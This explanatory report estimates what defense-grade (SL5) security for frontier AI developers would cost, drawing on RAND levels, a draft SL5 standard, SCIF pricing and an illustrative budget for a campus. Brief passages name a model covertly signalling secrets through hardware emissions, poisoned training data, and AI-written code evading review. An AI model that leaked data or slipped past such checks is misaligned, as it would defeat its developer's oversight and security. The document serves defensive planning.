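# The cost in money and speed of defense-grade security for frontier AI research

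## What is defense-grade security for an AI developer?

Defense-grade security is protection meant to withstand the intelligence services of the most capable states. Governments have mostly reserved it for weapons programs and secret intelligence. In the mid-2020s, security researchers and some AI companies began to ask what it would take to extend it to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It involves guarded buildings, isolated networks, vetted staff and specialized hardware. These measures require money, computing power or researchers' time, and experts disagree about how much.

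### What a state could steal or spoil

The most obvious target is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model. They are stored as a very large file, and anyone who copies it can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organization RAND (2024) used outside estimates to show why theft is attractive. Training had cost about $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a model of that kind cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Those models are now several generations old, but a thief still avoids the cost of training. A state that held the weights could use the model for hacking or weapons research without its developer watching. In *Security*, a conference talk on data centers and model weights, Lisa Thiergart (2025) adds that a thief can remove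 the safety training.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished methods for building better models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to the 2024 work, cites a statistical estimate that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. A state short of advanced chips could make up part of the shortage by stealing methods. Unlike stolen weights, which give the thief one model, a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, provided the thief has the chips and engineers to use it.

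Weights fill terabytes, so a developer has some chance of noticing when someone tries to steal a copy. A secret may fit in a few lines of code, and participants in the RAND workshop behind the 2026 study thought that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

The integrity of training is the third thing at risk. An attacker could do harm by altering the training data or the model, without stealing anything. Thiergart argues that sabotage would tempt a rival state even if it had already caught up, and that the temptation would grow once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, because a developer might then be unable to recover from a delay of weeks. This is a forecast, and she gives no example of it happening. RAND's two studies focus on theft and mostly leave out sabotage. Many measures, such as giving fewer people access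 to the weights, would help against both, but meeting RAND's benchmark against theft does not show that a developer's models are safe from tampering.

### RAND's five levels

RAND grades a developer's security by the strongest attacker it can stop. For the 2024 study, its researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and defined five classes of attacker with their help. The people, time and money given below for a single operation are part of those definitions, not measurements of real operations.

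| Level | Attacker it should stop | People and time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Leading state hacking agencies, in their standard operations | About 100 people, a year | Up to $10 million |
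| SL5 | The most capable states, in their top-priority operations | About 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures in the SL3 row don't apply to insiders, who have far less money and skill than a syndicate but already have access.

The budgets understate a state's capabilities. A large intelligence service already has infrastructure built over decades, legal protection at home and the ability to intercept communications. It may also have a stock of software flaws that nobody else has found, and using one more of them costs it little.

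By RAND's definitions, a leading cyber power can run more than 100 SL4-class operations a year, but only a handful of targets in the world face SL5-class operations. A developer therefore needs SL5 only if it expects to be one of those targets. Thiergart thinks it should expect to be, because very capable models would be among the most valuable resources on earth.

To decide which security measures belong at which level, RAND listed 38 methods of attack and rated how feasible each was for each class of attacker. It assigned each measure to the lowest level whose attacker could plausibly use the method the measure blocks. Eight of the methods were feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes, so a company that had prepared only for criminals might have no defense against them.

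RAND promises less at higher security levels. An SL3 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" of the operations it faces.

### What the upper levels ask for

A developer can meet SL3 and still operate much like an ordinary company. It reduces the number of people who can access the weights, makes them work through software that limits copying, watches for insider threats and maintains two independent layers of defense. SL4 requires four independent layers and SL5 requires eight. Under RAND's benchmark, developers at SL4 and above also can't rely on ordinary software or general-purpose hardware at critical points. For example, a physical device has to limit how fast data can leave.

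SL4 also includes confidential computing. Companies routinely encrypt data on disks and in transit, but processors ordinarily work on it unencrypted, and whoever controls the machine can read it then. Confidential computing uses hardware features to keep the data encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside an isolated part of the chip that the machine's operator cannot read. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for protecting weights, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024.

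An air gap is the absence of any network connection between a protected system and the outside world. Anyone moving data across it has to carry the data by hand, past whatever checks the developer has set up. RAND's SL5 benchmark puts all weights behind an air gap except those in production use. This is a big exception, because a model that answers customers over the internet cannot be cut off from it. RAND thought companies would need new research and new devices before they could run such a service at SL5. Air gaps can also fail. RAND counts digital access to air-gapped networks among its 38 methods of attack, and mentions a $180 USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device.

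A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building built to US government rules for handling the most sensitive intelligence. Staff leave their phones outside. It is built to keep in sound and, where the rules require shielding, the faint electromagnetic signals from computers that a nearby receiver can pick up. RAND's SL5 benchmark requires protection equivalent to the government's standard for such material. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think a developer protecting its secrets at this level might need several such facilities, which can take years to build and accredit.

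Compartmentalization means giving each person only the information their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treat it as the main defense for algorithmic secrets, for which they wrote a separate set of five levels matched to the same five attackers. At the second level, staff informally share sensitive work only with the teams that need it. The third adds formal lists of who may know what, and the fourth adds encryption between the groups. The fifth bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments, a rule they single out as particularly hard on AI research, where people often have to combine ideas from several areas. A developer can mix levels, such as SL4 for its weights and the second level for its algorithmic secrets.

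RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about whether the highest levels would stop a determined state. At the extremes, some thought the SL3 measures would already be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could significantly hinder a top-priority state operation. If the first group is right, a developer wastes whatever it spends above SL3. If the second group is right, SL5 cannot meet its own definition, which is to stop such operations, although its measures might still defeat lesser ones. The case for paying for SL5 therefore depends on the truth lying somewhere in between, and RAND's support for that is expert judgment rather than a trial of a complete SL5 system.

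The measures that most reduced productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial, both in 2024 and among the 20 experts in the later study. In that later group, those who wanted strong security and those who stressed its cost mostly agreed that it would be costly and that the threat called for it. They disagreed about whether protecting a particular company's secrets was worth the disruption. Some experts with backgrounds in ordinary cybersecurity doubted the value of shielded rooms and soundproofing, which most of those with backgrounds in intelligence considered essential.

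### Where developers stand

In 2024 RAND concluded that no one could yet achieve SL5, and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies. In May 2025 Thiergart estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, that a few might have started on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She described this as her own estimate because no company states its level publicly. That same month Anthropic described more than 100 of its own security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers outside government, which is roughly the SL3 class.

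About a year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* rated frontier companies' security as roughly equivalent to SL3, with a few measures from higher levels. Anthropic, for example, allowed only approved programs to run, which is an SL4 measure. It also capped the flow of data out of its secure systems, but it used network settings to do this, whereas SL4 calls for hardware. Alongside these measures, the essay lists several lapses in the spring of 2026, including the accidental publication of source code for Anthropic's coding tool.

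According to a security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic said its current protections don't cover sophisticated insiders or states that use novel chains of unknown flaws. It added that no frontier developer, including itself, meets the bar of defending against these attackers. Anthropic has little reason to understate its own security, so its admission about itself deserves weight, but it can know less about its rivals' defenses. The commentary also describes an April 2026 incident in which contractors at data-labeling firms exploited a flaw in a vendor's platform and obtained a key that let them use several models for about two weeks, including Mythos Preview, which was restricted at the time. No weights leaked, but the contractors were far less capable than a state intelligence service.

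These judgments suggest that the leading companies gained about one level between 2025 and 2026 and have not reached SL4. The evidence is thin, because different people made the estimates without a common test, and none cites an outside audit against RAND's levels. Attackers' capabilities have also changed since 2024. *Closing the AI Security Gap* argues that the newest models may rival some of the best-resourced hacking groups. If so, a smaller team with good software could match the 100 people in RAND's SL4 definition.

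Anthropic plans to go further. In the October 2026 version of its safety roadmap, it aims to complete most of a long list of measures by July 2027 that would make its systems, buildings and working practices harder to attack. In May, it had said it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. Thiergart's own group, the SL5 Task Force, is more ambitious. According to its paper *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group wants US developers to be able to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to. It has roughly 50 participants from AI companies, chip makers, data-center operators and government, and its planned work includes a draft technical standard. Without a change of course, the group expects AI to be automating AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

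### Four kinds of burden

People who talk about "the cost" of SL4 or SL5 may have any of four things in mind.

One-time spending goes on buildings, shielding, new hardware and the engineering to design it. The developer also pays every year for guards, vetting, security staff, constant test attacks, and replacing equipment early so that nobody has long to tamper with it.

Security measures can also reduce a developer's computing power, even when they require no new spending. Encryption takes up some of a chip's capacity. SL5 also adds deliberate noise and delays so that an eavesdropper cannot learn anything from how long a computation takes, and the delays reduce the amount of work a machine can do.

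Lost research time is the delay that security causes even when a developer has enough money and chips. A researcher waits for an approval, cannot ask a colleague in another compartment, or has to travel to a secure site for a task that used to take ten minutes at home. This delay is usually expressed as a slowdown, the percentage by which security reduces the pace of research. In the 2026 RAND study, such constraints are minimal at the first two security levels, noticeable at the third, and likely to reshape the whole organization at the fourth and fifth. Thiergart expects the compartmentalization typical of secret government programs to have "prohibitive productivity costs" for AI companies. She also considers US security clearances too slow for an industry that employs so many foreign citizens.

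A rich developer can cover the first two burdens by raising capital, and can replace lost computing power if it can find the chips. Lost research time is harder to make up, because each researcher it adds must be vetted and might leak secrets. The four burdens also begin at different times. A company can put up a shielded building years ahead without slowing its researchers, who slow down only when they have to work inside it. Under the task force's plan, which relies on this gap, developers would prepare early and put off the restrictions until they judge that the threat requires them.

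## What would the draft SL5 standard require a developer to change?

RAND's benchmark lists the protections an SL5 developer should have but gives little detail on how they would fit together in a working company. The SL5 Task Force has produced the most concrete design so far. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out the networks, chips, buildings and staff rules a developer would need, and states which parts are uncertain.

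Six members of the task force wrote version 0.1 of the standard, dated March 2026. By then about 100 people had joined the group's technical work, including security engineers from frontier developers. The acknowledgments list OpenAI's head of information security, Anthropic's deputy head, and a former cybersecurity director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency. They include a note that the people named don't necessarily endorse the contents. The list is good evidence that company security staff informed the design, but not that their employers will build it.

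The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. It is a set of additions to a long catalogue of security controls from NIST, the US standards agency. According to the draft, a developer would probably also need most of the controls in existing high-security baselines, so the changes described here are only part of the total. NIST has begun its own work on the subject, but its *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a July draft, offers only basic recommendations.

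Each developer would decide for itself which models are dangerous enough to need this protection, which the draft calls covered models. A company that set the threshold high could leave most of its work unchanged. The draft is written mainly for a company close to automating AI research, whose best models would be worth more inside the company than as a product. That assumption matters because the public cannot reach any part of the protected network, so the developer could not sell access to a covered model over the internet.

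### A network inside a network

The outer layer of the design is the SL5 Network, which is air-gapped from the outside world. Developers would build, train and internally use their models on it. The network can span several sites, so a researcher could work from an office in San Francisco while the chips are in a distant data center. This addresses Thiergart's concern, raised in her 2025 talk, that it would be extremely hard to get top engineers to move to the desert to be near the machines.

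Data sent between the sites travels over long cables that a spy could tap, so the developer installs at least two encryption devices in a row, from different manufacturers, at each end of a link. An attacker who finds a flaw in one still has to break the other. The NSA calls this the Rule of Two.

The SL5 Network contains one or more weight enclaves, which are isolated inner networks for covered models and every system that directly accesses their weights. Developers use these enclaves to train the models, run them to get answers (inference), and study their internal workings (mechanistic interpretability). Weaker models and other systems stay in the outer network.

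Only approved software can run in an enclave. The developer has to test each program and sign it cryptographically, so that the chips can reject any code without a valid signature. The draft standard also bans interactive coding in enclaves. In an interactive session, a researcher types a few lines, looks at the result and types some more, so there is no finished program to test and sign beforehand. The rules are looser on the outer network, where people and AI models can run experimental code before it has passed a full human review, provided that it runs in a confined environment with few privileges.

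Each enclave also has a bandwidth cap, the kind of hardware limit on the rate of outgoing data that RAND asks for from SL4 upward. Most useful results, such as a written answer or a chart, are tiny compared with a model's weights. With a low enough cap, an attacker who had taken over the software and escaped detection would still need an impractically long time to copy the weights out. This works only if a model is much larger than the output researchers need from it. Under the draft standard, a developer needs some other protection where that isn't true, and each developer sets its own limit.

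The cap also means researchers have to limit how much output leaves the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers, or combining results before they leave. They also suggest sending out only the outline of an experiment and having a less capable model in the outer network run it. These measures reduce bandwidth use, but researchers may lose information that would have explained a strange result or have to rely on a worse model.

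Everything that comes in from outside, including training data, prompts, code and images, first enters a staging area physically separate from the internal systems. Automated tools search it for adversarial content, such as poisoned training data, which an attacker has altered to plant a hidden flaw in the model. Clean data can then move inside, while suspicious data goes into quarantine, where people review all of it or a sample. The developer also records which version of the tools checked each item, so that it can rescan old data when the tools improve.

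The draft standard would also require changes to AI accelerators, the specialized chips that train and run models. Under a stricter form of confidential computing, each accelerator would itself control which parts of its memory the host computer can read. It would also encrypt data it sends to other accelerators and resist physical tampering. Current chips don't meet these requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on the host computer's processor for some of this protection, and commercial chip makers don't claim to stop physical attacks.

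Current systems also have no defense against an attacker who combines several permitted operations to leak data. Future chips might prevent this by checking the order of operations. A developer could instead bundle operations into larger units and verify that each unit is safe, which requires no help from the chip maker but makes the software harder to write. For the other features, the developer has to approach chip makers while they are still designing the chip, because spending more at the last minute won't solve the problem.

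Much of this difficulty comes from doing research in a secure facility. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) describes an SL5 facility that only runs finished models, and concludes that organizations could start building one now with proven technology. Such a facility has fixed software and limited connectivity. A research company changes its software all the time, so it needs a safe way to keep approving new code.

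### Buildings and people

The draft would require all SL5 Network equipment, and every desk from which someone can use it, to be in a "Red Zone", a space built to some of the government's SCIF rules. Its walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken, soundproofed barrier. It has no windows unless safety codes require them, and people enter through a small chamber with interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video-conferencing equipment are forbidden.

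Shielding around the Red Zone blocks radio signals from the equipment, and special power equipment keeps spies from learning anything from the electricity supply. Racks that process covered models also need shielded enclosures that weaken signals by 100 decibels, a ten-billion-fold reduction in power. The draft standard addresses both human spies and the possibility that an advanced AI model could deliberately vary its hardware's emissions to send out a secret message. Traffic from an enclave must run through a hardened, alarmed conduit where it leaves the Red Zone, even if it is encrypted. Ordinary SCIF rules require this only for unencrypted traffic.

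A developer might be able to skip some of the construction rules if it is worried only about theft of weights and encryption keys. It would need to follow more of them to protect algorithmic secrets or prevent sabotage. The company's own security chief or site manager would certify the building, so the developer would not have to wait for government accreditation. The draft standard lists as an open question whether self-certification gives any meaningful assurance.

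Every job would have one of five sensitivity levels, from SenL-1 for ordinary corporate access to SenL-5 for people who look after the weights. All staff would fill in a disclosure form modeled on the US government's form for security clearances. At the top two levels, the company would also interview the employee and their references. It would repeat the screening every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. From SenL-3 upward, staff would have to report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs. From SenL-4, they would also have to notify the company of travel, and at SenL-5 they would face restrictions that continue after they leave.

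The rule for entering Red Zones may be the most expensive part of the personnel system. Only SenL-5 staff could enter without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff, would need a SenL-5 escort for the whole visit, and two authorized people would have to be present at all times. Since every desk on the SL5 Network is in a Red Zone, a researcher would need either the highest clearance or a constant escort to log in.

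The authors probably did not intend this, because elsewhere they describe SenL-5 as a level for custodians of the weights. A later wording of the vetting rule, in the SL5 Task Force's *Personnel Screening*, refers to unescorted access to weight enclaves instead. If the task force narrows the entry rule in the same way, far fewer people will need the highest clearance.

### One experiment, today and under the draft

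Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether her company's best model has an internal signal that shows when it is unsure of an answer. The timings in this example are also hypothetical.

Today a researcher might read a public paper, download its code and adapt it in an interactive session on the company's computers. The session loads the model's weights and records the model's internal activity while it answers a few thousand questions. The first chart looks wrong, so she corrects a line of code and reruns the experiment a few minutes later. By evening she has tried 20 variations and sent the best charts to a colleague.

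She already works under some security rules. In May 2025, Anthropic described controls that included limits on software and outgoing data, formal procedures for changing systems, and a requirement that two people authorize certain actions. Practice was less strict elsewhere, and Thiergart said that same month that some weights were still on researchers' laptops.

Under the draft, the same experiment would acquire these steps:

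| Stage | Added step | Main burden |
|---|---|---|
| Starting work | She leaves her phone outside and enters a Red Zone, with an escort if she lacks SenL-5 clearance | One-time spending on the building, yearly spending on vetting and escorts, some research time |
| Importing the code and questions | Both go through the staging area, and a person may review anything the tools flag | Yearly spending on screening, research time |
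| Writing a first version | She tests her code on a weaker model in the outer network | Research time, some computing power |
| Moving the code to the enclave | The company tests and signs it, and two people approve the operation if company rules require it | Research time, yearly spending on reviewers |
| Running it | The chips check the signature and encrypt data as it moves between them | One-time spending on hardware, some computing power |
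| Getting the results | Software in the enclave reduces the recordings to a summary that fits under the bandwidth cap | Research time, if the summary leaves out something she needs |
| Correcting and rerunning | Each change to the code requires new testing and a new signature | Research time, for every change |
| Sharing the charts | Her colleague views them on the SL5 Network, inside a Red Zone | Research time |

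A researcher can import a paper's code once and use it for months, but she may have to correct her own code 20 times in a day. If testing and signing each correction took an hour, they would add 20 hours of waiting, or two and a half working days. She could reduce the wait by submitting several variations together, but she often won't know what to try next until she has seen the last result.

A developer might also sign one flexible tool and let researchers change its settings without further approval. That would remove much of the waiting for routine experiments, but it would make the tool harder to test, because reviewers would have to consider every combination of settings an attacker might use.

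The draft would add fewer steps to an experiment that never uses a covered model's weights. A researcher could test a new training method on a small model in the outer network. She would still have to enter the Red Zone and wait for outside data to clear screening, but she could edit and rerun her code freely. The delay to a company's research would therefore depend heavily on how much of it needs direct access to the company's best models.

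It also depends on whether people or AI models do the research. The main use the authors foresee is AI models that write and run experiments themselves. These models don't need an office or an escort, and they can run most of their code in the confined environments of the outer network. But any code that needs direct access to covered weights must first be tested and signed. If people have to review that code, a system that writes thousands of experiments a day could produce a long queue. Automating the review would shorten the queue, but the company would then rely on software to catch attacks by a state or by the AI model that wrote the code.

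Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate how much time or money any of these steps would take, but measurements may follow. The task force plans to build a prototype SL5 data center with frontier developers, according to *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from MATS, a training program for AI safety researchers. The task force's planned research includes implementing an air gap and benchmarking researchers' productivity.

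### What the authors leave open

The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether a private company can vet people well enough. A company can use only information that the law lets private employers obtain, and a hostile intelligence service may prepare a recruit to pass checks limited to that information. The draft suggests that developers may need classified contracts, information from the government or new laws. The later wording of the vetting rule lets a developer choose between a formal government partnership and its own system, and rates the partnership as the stronger protection. But a partnership could also bring back the slow clearances that Thiergart considers unworkable for this industry. The draft does not yet settle how to vet foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how closely a company can monitor staff in states with strict privacy laws, such as California and Illinois.

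Screening outside data is an even weaker point. The draft SL5 standard acknowledges that the best available tools can't reliably catch adversarial content from a sophisticated attacker, the kind SL5 is meant to stop. It still requires screening, along with investment in better detectors. Screening would stop cruder attacks, and the records would help a developer find poisoned data later. But until detection improves, it would delay researchers without providing SL5-level protection. Stricter detectors would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms for human reviewers to check.

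Several unsettled details could greatly change the cost. The draft SL5 standard leaves open whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building, and whether the racks need the full 100 decibels of shielding. It is also uncertain whether suitable chips will be available in time for the task force's target of 2028 or 2029.

### Why one model might have to stay in one place

Each weight enclave must be in a single facility. A developer can have several enclaves in different places, but it can't connect them directly by network. If it wants to move more data out of an enclave than the bandwidth cap allows, someone has to carry the data on encrypted drives.

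The bandwidth cap could prevent a developer from training one model across several data centers. Usually, each site in such training has a copy of the model and works on different data. At each step, the sites calculate how the weights should change, then combine these adjustments, called gradients, to keep their copies identical. A full set of gradients is roughly as large as the weights, so a connection fast enough to exchange gradients is also fast enough for someone to steal the weights. The cap is meant to rule out any such connection.

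Encryption protects the data from someone who taps the cable, but an attacker who controls the equipment at one end might still be able to redirect it. The draft SL5 standard expresses uncertainty about whether even several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance link safe against a state, and it requests evidence.

Carrying drives between sites would be far slower. For example, sites that exchange gradients once a minute do so 1,440 times a day, while a daily courier would allow one exchange. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily deliveries as a speculative option for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. This might tolerate long gaps better than other kinds of training, because each site can spend much of its time generating and scoring attempts. Thiergart and colleagues also accept that their rule may make training across sites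 infeasible. If so, a developer would have to fit each training run for a covered model into one facility, and the power and chips there would limit the run's size.

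## How much money would it cost?

The most direct published figure comes from *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 proposal by Sella Nevo for the Institute for Progress, a US think tank. Nevo, who also worked on RAND's 2024 study, estimates that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost "tens of billions" of dollars. He wants the US Department of Defense or Department of Energy to lead construction. The government would own the facilities and run them with private partners, as it does with the national laboratories. It would first build small pilot sites that could run finished models but not carry out the main stage of training.

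This is one expert's order-of-magnitude estimate for a construction program, and it covers the data centers as well as their protection. Nevo doesn't say how many facilities the money would buy, how large they would be or whether it would also pay for the chips. To work out what security adds, we need to know what an unprotected data center costs.

The research group Epoch AI has modeled a typical US data center with one gigawatt of computing equipment, about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Owning and running it would cost about $8.5 billion a year, with the price of the building and equipment spread over their working lives. Construction averaged about $10.7 million per megawatt in 2025, according to figures from the property firm JLL in PitchBook's *Iran War Raises New Risks for AI Datacenters* (2026). At that rate, a gigawatt would cost about $10.7 billion before chips,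 servers and networking.

Epoch AI's model also implies a price for the equipment. The model converts purchase prices into yearly costs by multiplying them by 0.13 for buildings and by 0.24 for servers and networking, which have shorter lives. A $10.7 billion building therefore accounts for about $1.4 billion of the yearly cost, and electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion under Epoch AI's assumptions. If the remaining $6.5 billion a year all goes to equipment, the equipment costs about $27 billion to buy, and the whole gigawatt costs about $38 billion. This is a rough calculation from a model and a market average, and it slightly overstates the equipment price because some of the $6.5 billion goes to maintenance, wages and taxes.

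An ordinary gigawatt campus already costs tens of billions. Nevo's figure could cover one such campus with a modest security premium, a smaller campus with an enormous premium, or several buildings without their chips, so we can't use it to work out how much SL5 adds.

In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, also from RAND, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) compared four ways of getting developers to improve their security, ranking the costs rather than estimating them. They judged that mandatory government standards would protect best against states and would probably also cost the industry the most. A firmer price may not be possible until there are engineering drawings. In August 2026, RAND urged interested organizations to begin detailed design and prototyping of data centers that only run finished models.

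### Secure buildings, guards and vetting

SCIFs have the best-known prices of any part of the design because defense contractors build them regularly. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* gives a range of $350 to $1,000 per square foot. According to Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026), larger SCIFs cost around $500 per square foot, while smaller or more complex ones often exceed $1,000. Bisnow's *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* reports that prices frequently exceed $500. These figures are industry rules of thumb and may not all include the same things, since some may cover only the work inside an existing building.

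The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012) is the best official source for comparing the cost of a SCIF with that of an ordinary office. This planning worksheet expired in 2014, so its ratios are more useful than its prices. The planner starts with the cost of an ordinary office and adds a percentage for each SCIF feature. One set of percentages covers construction, and another covers security labor, including people who watch the building work to stop anyone from planting a listening device.

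The first column below is the Corps' example, a 7,500-square-foot SCIF in the United States with a low or medium threat rating and no electromagnetic shielding. The second column applies the same worksheet and base price to a site of at least 50,000 square feet, with shielding and the highest threat rating. The second site is closer to what the draft SL5 standard describes.

| Cost per square foot, 2012 prices | Corps' example | Large shielded site, highest threat |
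|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office | $252 | $252 |
| Extra construction | $202 | $353 |
| Security labor | $227 | $328 |
| Total | About $680 | About $930 |

The secure building costs 2.7 times as much as an ordinary office in the first case and 3.7 times as much in the second. A contractor quoted in Construction Equipment Guide gave a wider range, based on much older prices. He said the most basic SCIF cost twice as much as conventional office space, which was then $30 to $35 per square foot, while the most secure could cost $300 per square foot. That is about nine times his office price, far above any ratio in the Corps' worksheet, probably in part because his office price looks too low to include the building itself.

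The Department of Defense's *DoD Facilities Pricing Guide* (2026) averages prices from actual contract awards for ordinary buildings, so it comes closest of the sources here to measuring cost. But its averages leave out cybersecurity, the installation of intrusion detection systems and any protection against terrorism beyond the required minimum. A developer who starts from these averages would have to add those costs.

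SCIF prices should be a fairly good guide to the cost of securing the offices where researchers work, but a weaker guide for data halls, the large rooms that hold the servers. Under the draft standard from Thiergart and colleagues, openings for power, cooling and fire suppression must not leave gaps in the secure barrier. These openings are few and small in an office but large in a data hall, which needs more power and cooling.

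Guards are easier to price. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or about five full-time guards once holidays and sickness are included. Assuming each guard costs $150,000 a year in pay, training and equipment, one post costs $750,000 a year. The number of posts depends on the threat. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that former officials, lawyers and people in the industry suggest data centers might move closer to the security of nuclear plants.

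There is no good figure for what vetting costs per person. The US government tracks its agencies' spending on security clearances, but ClearanceJobs, a news site for clearance holders, describes the recent figures as volatile. An older official breakdown shows how agencies divided their security spending. The National Archives' *2005 Report on Cost Estimates for Security Classification Activities* estimated that they spent $7.7 billion on protecting classified information in the 2005 financial year, including $3.6 billion on information technology, $1.15 billion on personnel security and about $1 billion on physical security. If a developer's spending followed the same pattern, protecting its computers would cost more than its guards, locks and vetting combined.

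### Benchmarks from defense contractors and banks

The Pentagon has estimated what stronger cybersecurity costs a single company. Its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) program checks whether contractors protect sensitive but unclassified information. The rule that put the program into contracts took effect on November 10, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). According to the Department of Defense, the highest of CMMC's three levels adds 24 requirements from a NIST catalogue of enhanced protections.

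For Level 3, the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024) gives these estimates per company:

| | Larger firm | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| One-time engineering | $21.1 million | $2.7 million |
| Engineering every year | $4.12 million | $490,000 |
| Assessment and first declaration of compliance | $39,021 | $9,050 |

These figures are official forecasts of what companies would spend. They cover only the step from Level 2 to Level 3, since a firm must already have passed Level 2. An outside Level 2 assessment costs between $105,000 and $118,000, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Department of Defense CMMC 2.0 final rule published*. Most of the money goes on changing the systems. For a larger firm, the Level 3 assessment costs less than 0.2 percent as much as the one-time engineering work.

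The CMMC figures are a reasonable minimum for a developer's ordinary office network. They are far too low for SL5, because the program protects unclassified documents and doesn't call for shielded buildings or new kinds of chip. Even ten times the Pentagon's one-time estimate would be $211 million, or about 0.4 percent of the price of a $50 billion campus.

Figures also exist for companies that handle classified information, but only as industry-wide totals. In the 2010 financial year, US agencies spent about $10.17 billion on the classification system and industry spent another $1.25 billion, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2011). FCW's *Why it's time for a major tech overhaul of the classification system* (2018) reports that by 2017 government spending had risen to more than $18.3 billion, but contractors' spending to only $1.5 billion.

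The contractors' totals may understate what secrecy would cost other companies. The government investigates contractors' staff for clearances and collects intelligence on the spies who target them. A developer that tightened its security without government help would have to buy its own versions of these services or do without them. The totals also combine many contractors, some of which may have only a few people who handle secrets.

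Large banks are another possible comparison, since they hold valuable data and face capable criminals. Analysts often express a bank's security spending as a share of its technology budget, but that share would mislead if applied to an AI developer. If a bank spent 10 percent on security, the same share of a $50 billion campus would be $5 billion. That figure could be too high, because most of the campus's price is for chips, and doubling the number of chips doesn't double the number of guards, red-team tests or security engineers it needs. It could also be too low, because a bank can buy ordinary commercial security products, while some of the hardware SL5 needs doesn't exist yet.

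### An illustrative budget for a $50 billion campus

The budget below is illustrative. At the prices worked out earlier, $50 billion would buy a campus of about 1.3 gigawatts, with roughly $14 billion for the buildings and $36 billion for the equipment. In this example, the campus has four million square feet of data halls, 10,000 server racks, 2,000 researchers and engineers who need secure desks, and another 1,000 people with access.

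The low budget assumes that only a quarter of the campus needs the strictest protection and chip makers add most of the security features to their standard products. The high budget applies the strictest protection everywhere and assumes the developer pays extra for special hardware. The prices for racks, chips, staff and tests are round numbers chosen for the example. Only the SCIF prices and the CMMC estimate behind the engineering figures come from published sources.

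| Item | Low assumption | Low cost | High assumption | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure offices, 300,000 sq ft | $500 per sq ft | $150 million | $1,000 per sq ft | $300 million |
| Hardened data halls | Extra $500 per sq ft on 1 million sq ft | $500 million | Extra $1,000 per sq ft on 4 million sq ft | $4 billion |
| Shielded racks | 2,500 at $20,000 | $50 million | 10,000 at $100,000 | $1 billion |
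| Security features in chips and networks | 1% of equipment price | $360 million | 10% of equipment price | $3.6 billion |
| Design, software and testing | About 10 times the CMMC estimate | $200 million | About 50 times the CMMC estimate | $1 billion |
| **One-time total** | | **$1.26 billion** | | **$9.9 billion** |
| Guards, per year | 40 posts | $30 million | 200 posts | $150 million |
| Vetting, monitoring and escorts, per year | 3,000 people at $10,000 | $30 million | 3,000 people at $50,000 | $150 million |
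| Security engineers, per year | 200 at $500,000 | $100 million | 1,000 at $500,000 | $500 million |
| Red teams, per year | Four tests at $5 million | $20 million | Four tests at $25 million | $100 million |
| **Yearly total** | | **$180 million** | | **$900 million** |

The red teams are hired attackers who test the defenses. Nevo recommends quarterly tests like these, but wants the government's own hackers to run them because commercial testers can't reproduce a state's techniques.

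The one-time premium is about 2.5 percent of the campus price in the low budget and 20 percent in the high one. With yearly spending included, the five-year totals are about $2.2 billion and $14.4 billion. Neither total includes lost computing power, delays or slower research.

More than three quarters of the high budget's one-time spending goes to two items, the data halls and the features in chips and networks. Both costs depend on questions the draft SL5 standard leaves open. Most of the data halls need much less work if a weight enclave can be a few racks in a shielded room, but the high figure becomes more plausible if each enclave needs its own building. The chip premium depends on whether enough other customers want the same features for manufacturers to include them as standard.

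The yearly totals depend less on the design. The high budget of $900 million a year is 60 percent of what all US contractors together reported spending on classification in 2017, before adjusting for inflation. That suggests its staffing figures are generous, although none of those contractors had to protect a gigawatt of AI chips.

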